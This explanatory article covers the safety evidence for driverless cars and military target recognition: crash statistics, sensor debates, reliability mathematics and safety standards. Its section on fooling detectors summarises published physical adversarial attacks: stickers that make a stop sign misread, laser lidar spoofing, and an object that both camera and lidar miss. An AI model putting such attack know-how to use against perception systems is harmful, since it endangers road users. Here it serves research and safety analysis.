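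The lack of collisions or injuries in Waymo's 11 autumn incidents is weak evidence that driving into a construction zone is safe. Even if one such incident in ten led to a crash, there would be a 31 per cent chance of getting through 11 without one. Waymo also claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. But a good average over all roads is little guide to the risk to a worker behind a line of cones.

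Freeway speed weakens the other safeguards. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* notes that braking can resolve many confusing situations at 15 to 40 km/h, but at about 100 km/h stopping takes much longer and a remote agent's answer may come too late. At that speed a car covers 28 metres a second, so it travels 140 metres during a five-second wait for an answer.

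Clubic also cites Koopman's interview with The Verge. He believes Waymo has had trouble with details such as a gap between two cones since it moved to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples instead of following engineers' rules. Such software can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. His explanation fits the May incidents, but he is an outsider, and Waymo's own account does not rule out a fault in how the car ranks hazards.

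### A safe stop that needs to see

If a safe stop relies on the same perception system as normal driving, one error can defeat both.

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of staying where it was. One of its side cameras still had her legs in view, but the software did not recognise what the image showed. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

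Suppose a car's perception system loses track of someone nearby once in 10,000 hours, and a separate fault makes its safe stop dangerous one time in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, they happen together once in 10 million hours. If a tenth of the perception failures also make the safe stop dangerous, they happen together once in 100,000 hours.

Zoox reported a related weakness in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A stopped or very slow car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive off. Zoox already had a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, so the car did not depend on seeing someone it had just hit. That is a better design than Cruise's, but it does not protect someone who has fallen beside a parked car without being struck.

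### Fooling a detector on purpose

Unlike the weather, an opponent can look for conditions that defeat every safeguard at once. A failure rate per hour is then of little use, because the failures no longer happen by chance.

A neural network computes a score from many small pieces of visual evidence, including textures that people barely notice. Someone who alters an object's surface can lower the score for the correct label or raise the score for a wrong one. Camouflage causes misses by making an object resemble its background, while decoys cause false alarms by imitating a target's shape, heat or radar echo. If a designer lowers the detection threshold to find more camouflaged tanks, the system will usually mistake more decoys for tanks too.

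Early road experiments used academic classifiers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames taken from a moving car.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems in production cars. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than earlier studies suggested, probably in part because many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but most results did not carry over from one system to another.

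Suppose an attack hides a sign in 95 per cent of frames, and the car records 20 frames as it approaches. If errors were independent between frames, the car would miss the sign in all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. Detecting the sign in one frame is enough if the car stores that detection. Storing detections also helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign, because the car may store a brief false detection too.

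Distance and angle change how much of the pattern the camera captures. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a patch 30 centimetres wide spans 60 pixels at 10 metres but only 15 at 40 metres, where much of its detail is lost. From 60 degrees to the side, the patch looks half as wide. A pattern that works in a photograph may therefore fail for most of a car's approach. But an attacker can design the pattern to allow for these changes, so a failed attack from one position does not prove the detector safe.

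In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used laser light to make real objects disappear from a car's lidar data. They demonstrated attacks from up to 110 metres away. Against a car moving at 60 km/h, the attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was within 20 metres, its braking distance.

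A camera would still capture the missing object, so combining sensors can defeat this attack if the car brakes when either one detects an obstacle. But an attacker can also target both sensors, which is harder but possible. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues shaped a single object so that a system using both sensors missed it. Their attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and in simulation it made an industrial driving system crash in every run. The researchers also 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real sensors, but they did not crash a real car.

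Militaries publish far less about how their recognition systems cope with deception. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre recounts an American test of a system that detected people. Engineers spent six days training it on Marines walking, and then eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system had learned what a walking person looks like, and none of these Marines looked like one. A human guard would probably have noticed a moving box. The system is now old, so the result doesn't show how often current systems detect people.

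A human operator is not an independent check on the software when a decoy is designed to fool people too. In 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine's wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. An operator who confirms a target from the same distant image as the software may accept the same decoy. A view from another angle would be a better check, as would a heat measurement, which could show that the decoy has no warm engine.

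### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla began removing radar from its mass-market cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Waymo and Zoox combine cameras with lidar and radar. The two sides disagree about whether extra sensors catch errors or create them.

In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that lidar and radar reduce safety because the car has no way to determine which sensor is right when they disagree. The problem is real, since a radar that reacts to a metal sign over the road can make a car brake unnecessarily. Cameras are also cheap, cars need them anyway to read traffic lights and an officer's gestures, and human drivers rely mainly on their eyes.

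Removing a sensor does not make the remaining one more accurate. If a camera misses a lorry and a radar detects it, the car can detect from their disagreement that one of them is wrong. A camera-only car does not have this check. It can compare several cameras, but glare or fog may affect them all.

Removing radar did not end false braking either. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. The complaints came from owners of cars built around the time Tesla dropped radar, though that timing does not prove that the change caused the braking.

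Poor visibility is the more serious test for cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which the company's "Full Self-Driving" system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Investigators planned to examine whether the system could detect such conditions and respond appropriately. The crashes are consistent with the weakness engineers expect from cameras, but opening an inquiry does not establish a defect, and four crashes cannot show whether the system is riskier than other cars without a comparable figure for them.

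A YouTube test in March 2025 provided similar evidence. The engineer Mark Rober drove a car with lidar and a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, towards a child-sized dummy. The lidar car stopped in all six tests. The Tesla failed in thick fog, in heavy artificial rain, and when Rober hid the dummy behind a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The lidar maker Luminar supplied the lidar car, and there were too few runs to estimate a failure rate. The painted wall is also an unlikely hazard, but fog is a realistic one, and the cars' different results in fog have a plausible physical cause.

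The robotaxi recalls suggest that extra sensors prevent some errors much better than others. Zoox's vehicles carry several kinds of sensor and still drove into smoke. Waymo's vehicles detected the flood and the officer's signal but then failed to respond correctly. Extra sensors make a car less likely to miss a solid object, particularly in the dark or in glare. They help much less when a car fails to retain an instruction or ranks hazards wrongly.

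### Noticing the unfamiliar

A car could avoid some of these failures by slowing down when its software detects a scene unlike anything in its training data. The software can estimate how unfamiliar a scene is by comparing it with the training examples or by checking whether several networks disagree. But networks trained on similar images may all make the same error with high confidence, and checking for disagreement would then miss it.

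In Patel and Jung's lidar tests, the strict rejection thresholds that still met the error limit in new conditions also discarded most of the correct car detections. A car that ignored so many real vehicles would be dangerous, and if it instead stopped whenever its software was unsure, it would hardly move.

Unfamiliar scenes are rare, which makes this harder. Suppose a monitor flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million scenes produce 95 correct warnings and nearly 50,000 false ones. A car that meets a new scene every ten seconds would get 18 false warnings an hour. It could ease off the accelerator for every warning, but it could not make an emergency stop for every one. Waymo's June update used a mild response like this, slowing the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone.

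Developers can also try to make the detector itself more robust by adding fog, noise or misleading patterns to its training images. This helps most against the kinds of changes they included. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a network that correctly classified about 94 per cent of small test pictures, but only about 74 per cent when an attacker could slightly alter every pixel. The 74 per cent was a record for a standard laboratory test with only ten kinds of object, which is far simpler than a street. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the robustness of Nvidia's model also varied between driving situations.

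Waymo's closed-lane incidents are a harsher test because they happened on real roads and continued after the June update meant to fix the problem. Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove before and after the update, so readers cannot tell from the incident counts whether it reduced the rate.

Waymo's first remedy for floods used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, so it relied less on the cars' own decisions. A dirty camera or a badly trained network does not disable these controls, so they are a more independent safeguard than another model running on the same images. But they work only if the company knows which roads will flood. In May, Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

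## Whether rare failures can be measured

Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes often enough for people to count the incidents, but deaths are much rarer. A fleet twice as deadly as American drivers would have a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without killing anyone, so a record without deaths means little until someone calculates how many miles it must cover to be evidence of safety.

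### The rule of three

If a fleet causes deaths at a steady average rate of *r* per mile, and one death doesn't make another more likely, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−r × n)

If cars cause r deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is 5 per cent when r × n equals 3. After *n* miles without a death, statisticians can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it works for any rare failure.

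*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 3/n to equal that rate, *n* must be 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and doing so without a death would show only that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

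Each death raises the requirement.

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 711 million |

If a car kills someone after 274 million miles, the developer needs about 160 million more miles without another death, not one million.

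Safe fleets can also fail this test. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of that rate has a 74 per cent chance. A fleet only 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have to drive roughly 11 billion miles to demonstrate the improvement.

### The same limit in aviation software

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing could not establish the failure rates required of the most critical aviation software. Under the rule of three, showing a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand copies running non-stop would need more than 340 years to complete those hours.

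Butler and Finelli added that engineers could not avoid the problem by multiplying the failure rates of separately written versions of the software, because showing that the versions fail independently takes about as much testing as showing that the software meets the original target.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year. They considered someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it survives another *s* hours is

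P(survival) = t / (t + s)

Based on the test alone, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. It may be extremely reliable, but the test is too short to show it, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence.

### What prior evidence adds

Bayesian methods combine test results with what an assessor already believes. The assessor normally has to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which few people can do honestly. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states much less, and the calculation uses the worst case for whatever is left unstated.

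For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent sure, from design reviews and earlier tests, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate *h*. The method then assumes that the car is exactly at that tenth if the assessor is right, and only just worse than human drivers if the assessor is wrong. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are

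odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × e^(0.9 × h × n)

Reaching 95 per cent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 76 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 50 per cent sure needs 300 million miles, more than the rule of three requires.

The saving therefore depends on whether the initial 90 per cent is justified, and a company has an interest in choosing a high figure. If the evidence supported only 50 per cent, stopping at 76 million miles would leave the assessor 68 per cent sure instead of 95.

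Such methods can also guide a gradual release, in which a company starts with a few cars and adds more as long as nothing goes wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that this practice is inevitable because any claim of extreme reliability may be wrong. According to the same argument, conservative Bayesian methods can limit the risk at each step.

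### A model of hazards at junctions

Popov and colleagues also built a model that could supply some of the prior evidence. Their simulated car is in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at a junction or between junctions, whether it is travelling above or below 15 metres a second, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human traffic to estimate how often a car moves from one state to another.

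When a hazard appears, the perception system may detect it at once or miss it for a while. The driving policy (here, the planning software and its safety monitors) may then respond correctly or fail. An accident at more than 15 metres a second counts as serious.

In one experiment, the driving policy was perfect as long as the car detected hazards immediately. When the car initially overlooked one hazard in 1,000, the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving, was about 1 in 1,000. When it overlooked only one in 10,000, the risk was a tenth as high. When perception was perfect but the policy failed at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of a serious accident was 12 in 1,000.

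The researchers concluded that safety depends heavily on the driving policy. The comparison behind this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because one input is a share of hazards and the other is a rate over time. In the perception experiment, they also assumed that the car always detects an overlooked hazard after a short delay and never crashes before then. The model is more convincing as a guide to where better perception would help most, which in this example was fast driving between junctions.

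Some of the model's inputs are unknown, such as how often a hazard the car has detected still ends in an accident. The researchers tried a range of values to see which ones mattered. They acknowledge that once a fleet has driven far enough to measure its accident rate directly, the model would give a less certain answer from the same data. The model is therefore most useful to designers whose fleets haven't yet driven that far.

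### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has by far the longest public record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026, according to figures it released on 24 September. The company's own researchers compared its cars' crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

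| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and three serious ones instead of 58. If the human rates are treated as exact, the 95 per cent interval is about 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction in injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for serious ones.

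The results for single cities can be much less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15 per cent of the time by chance.

Outside researchers have found a similar pattern. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers read the crash descriptions that companies must send to NHTSA and counted 64 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That put Waymo's rate at 0.32 times the human rate (interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32).

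The IIHS study also helps explain the smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 per cent less often, a reduction that could be due to chance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), which examined 78 later crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag, found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

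### What the record shows about deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and its main results combine deaths with serious injuries.

If none of the three serious crashes killed anyone, the rule of three puts the fleet's rate of fatal crashes below 1.1 per 100 million miles. If one did, the bound rises to 1.7, and if all three did, to 2.9. The right human benchmark is also uncertain. The data that Teoh and colleagues collected for city streets imply that a human-driven car is involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because one fatal crash can involve several vehicles. Whether the fleet's upper bound falls below the human rate therefore depends on how many of the three crashes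 were fatal and which benchmark is used.

The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many deaths come from the same violent collisions. But a driverless car could also kill in ways that human drivers rarely do. The Cruise robotaxi, for example, could have killed the pedestrian it dragged. Injury statistics would do little to predict such deaths.

### Is the comparison fair?

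Critics object that Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Researchers can't easily remove the bad drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Old cars seem to matter less. In a study of 25 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent below those for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent below those for newer ones.

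Waymo's cars may also drive on easier roads. Neither comparison includes freeways, so the record is not evidence against California's ban. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has already mapped. In the IIHS sample, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The researchers couldn't correct for this difference because they didn't have mileage for each speed limit.

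Waymo replies that it adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. This adjustment is reasonable, but the comparison depends heavily on it. In San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's figure also allows for unreported crashes, and the two cover different areas and years. Overall, Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 and the IIHS benchmark is 1.49. Waymo's own rate of 0.67, which includes minor injuries that may never be reported to the police, is still 55 per cent below the lower benchmark.

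Unreported crashes complicate the comparison because Waymo must report its injury crashes, while human drivers fail to report about a third of theirs. Waymo corrects for this when it compares injury crashes. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, and the number of people the company claims avoided injury would fall from at least 841 to roughly 510. Waymo does not correct its comparisons for serious injuries or crashes that deploy airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

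About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain most of the difference.

Waymo has published its method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, so the company's authorship is a weaker objection than it first appears. But the IIHS study also had to use Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions. The Austin collision at a police-controlled junction suggests that such descriptions can leave out the most important facts. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

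Together, these objections cast much more doubt on the size of the reduction than on whether there was one. Waymo's fleet has very probably had a lower injury rate than human drivers on the city streets where it operates.

### How Tesla counts

Tesla's claims are harder to assess. Its executives had called a car using "Full Self-Driving" ten times safer than a human-driven one, and Elon Musk had used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes. In June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal then asked NHTSA to investigate these claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they object to several of Tesla's choices.

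Crash counts depend on how long the software is held responsible after it switches off. Tesla counts a crash against the software only if it was active within the five seconds before impact, while federal rules require a report if it was active within 30. If a driver takes over from a car that is drifting towards a barrier and hits the barrier eight seconds later, the crash appears in the federal data but not in Tesla's statistics. A short window has a sensible purpose, since a driver who has been in control for 25 seconds may have caused the crash alone. Tesla could settle much of the dispute over which window to use by publishing results for both.

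The senators also object that Tesla compares different kinds of crash, and that it compares its new cars with all American vehicles. The Swiss Re results imply that newer cars have about 20 per cent fewer injury claims than the average car. This difference biases the comparison, but it is far too small to explain a reduction of 85 per cent. Tesla also relies on data sent by the cars, and a badly damaged car may not send any.

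Even a perfect count of crashes wouldn't show how often Teslas would crash if this software drove them unsupervised. In most Teslas that use it, a driver supervises the software and corrects some of its errors, so the statistics measure the car and driver together.

### When an update changes the driver

The rule of three assumes the failure rate stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because dividing them by release would leave too few crashes in each group. The total is a fair measure of the fleet's past performance, but weaker evidence about the current software.

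The school bus recall shows how an update can introduce a fault. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

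Federal regulators said in December 2025 that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that rate, it would have driven about 22 million miles in the 11 weeks between the two releases. Over that distance, human drivers would have had four or five serious injury crashes, but on average only a quarter of a death. A release can therefore be out of date long before anyone could measure its death rate.

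Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. About three weeks later, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said they now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But by 1 December, Austin's school district had already reported another violation since the update, the 20th of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

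On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency found "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

This finding is serious, but it doesn't show that the fix made no difference. The cars have been on the road for almost a year since the fix, and the fleet has grown. At 3 to 4 million miles a week, they have driven perhaps eight times as far as they did with the faulty release, so twice as many incidents would mean a rate about a quarter as high. The cause of the incidents may also have changed. On 12 January, for instance, a car moved off because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

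Waymo told The Straits Times that it has received no citations since March. That would cover about 20 weeks of school, and the rule of three puts the rate below one citation every six or seven weeks. In autumn 2025, Austin alone had more than one a week. If buses still carry cameras and police still issue citations, the cars have improved a lot. NHTSA also needs to count incidents that never led to a citation, and Waymo could help by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars meet.

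### Whether simulation predicts the road

Developers try to compensate for the lack of miles by testing each release in simulation. They can replay a dangerous scene thousands of times with different speeds and positions, which no road test could do safely. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo (2023) presents such tests as evidence alongside its road miles.

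The fleet's later record broadly fits this pattern. Waymo's cars have had far fewer junction and single-vehicle crashes, with a smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes, where the other driver is often the one who fails to stop. This is a loose check, because the simulated crashes were all fatal and most of the real ones were not.

A developer could check its simulator more strictly by publishing a prediction before each release. If the simulator predicts 10 injury crashes in the next 20 million miles and 18 happen, it probably underestimates the risk, because chance alone would produce 18 or more only about once in 70 times. A prediction of 0.1 deaths can't be tested this way. People have to assume that a simulator that predicts minor crashes accurately also does so for fatal ones, which may involve different speeds, weather and sensor errors.

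Another weakness of reconstructing human crashes is that it leaves out mistakes that only a machine would make. For example, few human drivers would stop for a school bus and then drive past it to get out of its way. Waymo says it evaluates every release against its safety criteria before using it, so the August 2025 release must have passed. The tests evidently either did not include the school bus situation or did not treat the car's response as a failure.

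### Why field error rates for weapons are so uncertain

Robotaxis drive millions of miles a week on public roads, but a weapon with automatic target recognition may get only a few dozen test runs. If it identifies the target correctly in 30 runs out of 30, its error rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, according to the rule of three, which gives an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 300 runs without an error.

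Those runs would cover only one set of conditions. Five types of vehicle, four viewing angles, three distances and three kinds of weather make 180 combinations, and 30 runs for each would total 5,400. Armies also have few enemy vehicles to test against. Three hundred images of one captured tank taken on the same afternoon are not independent trials, because they all show the same paint, damage and light.

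Wars may not provide enough data either. Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in Iraq in 2003, and even if all nine engagements had succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as 28 per cent. A missed target may also go unrecorded because the crew never learns it was there.

A larger sample would not solve the problem if the enemy changes its behaviour. If a recogniser is tested equally on ten kinds of scene, and makes no errors in nine but gets 20 per cent wrong in the tenth, its average error rate is 2 per cent. An enemy that discovers the weakness will create the tenth kind of scene whenever it can, and the error rate in the field then approaches 20 per cent. The earlier test results become unreliable, as they do after a software update, but the enemy controls the timing.

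The Pentagon knew of these limits by 2001, when its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* described field tests of ATR as "limited in scope and duration". The department planned to extend the tests with synthetic images and to have an "honest broker" assess competing systems by standard tests. As with simulated roads, it is uncertain whether results from synthetic images hold in real conditions. The programme intended to compare results for real targets with results for targets inserted into images.

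Little of what armies have learned since then is public. Karlson and colleagues, one of whom works for the US Army, found that common detector scores predicted how accurately a simulated gun turret would aim at stationary targets 500 to 3,000 metres away. Scores from such a test can help engineers choose between two detectors, but they don't measure how often either one will pick out the wrong vehicle in battle.

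## What standards and laws require when no human can take over

Road miles and test runs can't show in advance that a machine will almost never kill someone, so standards and laws also require developers to explain why it should be safe. A developer who can count on a driver or pilot may leave some hazards to that person. If nobody can take over, the developer needs another safeguard against each of those hazards, such as a second sensor, a safe stop or a smaller operating domain, and evidence that the safeguard works.

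### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers cars that are dangerous even though every part works as designed. If a low sun blinds a working camera and the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the sun is the triggering condition and the camera's weakness in glare is a functional insufficiency. NHTSA's head used the term "functional insufficiency" when he criticised robotaxis that could not handle emergency scenes.

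The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | A low sun hides pedestrians, and the developer has seen it happen |
| Unknown | An odd-looking lorry that nobody tested, which the car would handle well | A road worker in yellow whom the car would take for a signpost, which nobody has noticed |

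Developers have to shrink both unsafe areas. For the low sun, they can add a radar, make the car slow down in glare, or keep it off the road at that hour, and then test whether the change works. They have to search for unknown hazards by driving, simulating unusual combinations of conditions, and studying other companies' crashes. Once they find a hazard, it counts as known and they can fix it.

The unknown unsafe area never becomes empty, so the developer has to argue that what remains is small. Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds of unsafe scenario will appear by counting the kinds seen exactly once. If 20 kinds each appeared once in 100,000 hours of driving, the car will at first meet a new kind about once every 5,000 hours. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, and it doesn't show how dangerous the next new scenario will be.

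The developer of a Level 2 car can argue that the driver will handle many of these surprises, though the evidence on inattentive drivers weakens that argument. In a driverless car, the software has to respond safely even to a scene its designers never considered.

### Standards for the AI and for the whole car

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 by addressing training data, testing of the trained model and monitoring after release.

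Its approach partly solves the tracing problem that makes DO-178C such a poor fit for neural networks. A developer can trace "report every pedestrian within 50 metres" to requirements for the data instead of to lines of code. Those requirements might include enough images of people who are crouching, using wheelchairs or wearing yellow, and a reviewer can check whether those images exist. The specification doesn't set a number of images or a permitted error rate, and even a complete data set doesn't guarantee that the network learned the right thing from it.

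ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of whole driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. UL 4600, first published in 2020 and drafted mainly by Koopman, is for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics or explains why a topic doesn't apply. Many of these topics are jobs that drivers do without thinking, such as noticing a strange noise from a wheel or checking that the passengers have sat down. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a test that the car must pass.

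All four documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them.

### One branch of a safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis on city streets at up to 50 km/h. One branch of its safety case might look like this:

- **Top claim:** the car poses no unreasonable risk within its operating domain.
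- **Claim about pedestrians:** it does not hit people whom a careful driver would have avoided.
- **Claim about perception:** it reports any pedestrian in plain view at least 35 metres ahead. With half a second of latency and braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs 31 metres to stop.
- **Evidence:** in 3,000 recorded encounters with different pedestrians, it never reported one too late.

By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a late report put the rate of late reports below 1 in 1,000. That isn't enough on its own, because a fleet that has to brake for 1,000 pedestrians a day could still report one too late every day. For a car with a driver, the company might add a claim that the driver will brake. Without a driver, it needs another safeguard, such as a separate lidar channel that triggers the brakes, and evidence that the channel still works when the main system fails.

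A reviewer might then find that only 40 of the encounters took place in low sun. Those 40 show only that the rate of late reports in low sun is below about 7.5 per cent. The perception claim is therefore unproven for low sun, and so are the claims that depend on it. The company can collect more recordings, make the car drive more slowly in glare, or exclude those hours from the car's operating domain.

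The company should also keep checking the claim after release. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show a claim is wrong before anyone gets hurt. Here the company would count late reports on the road, and a rate above 1 in 1,000 would disprove its claim.

Indicators that predict crashes are harder to find. A paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs in October describes how the European Commission tested some on American data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Of the indicators reported, distance to the vehicle ahead performed best. Using it to compare a crash with a stretch of normal driving would correctly identify the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time. The data came from human drivers, so driverless cars may show different warning signs.

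### Regulation 157 and the driver on call

UN Regulation 157 has applied since 2021 to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023. When the system needs the driver, it must request a takeover and keep driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning a safe stop, unless a severe failure forces it to begin sooner. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds.

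Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in experiments, but some drivers will need longer, and a sleeping driver may not respond at all. The regulation therefore requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available and to stop if nobody takes over. The car must also handle sudden hazards itself, because no driver on call could respond in time.

For some of these hazards the regulation sets fixed limits. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

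TTC = v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres a second, and the time is in seconds. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before braking at 6 m/s². If the difference is 10 metres a second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. An authority can test this on a track, and the car either hits the other vehicle or doesn't.

### What Regulation 185 demands

Regulation 185 covers automated driving much more broadly, including vehicles without a driver's seat. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026 with a companion, Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the drafters relied more on the manufacturer's safety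 management, safety case and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests.

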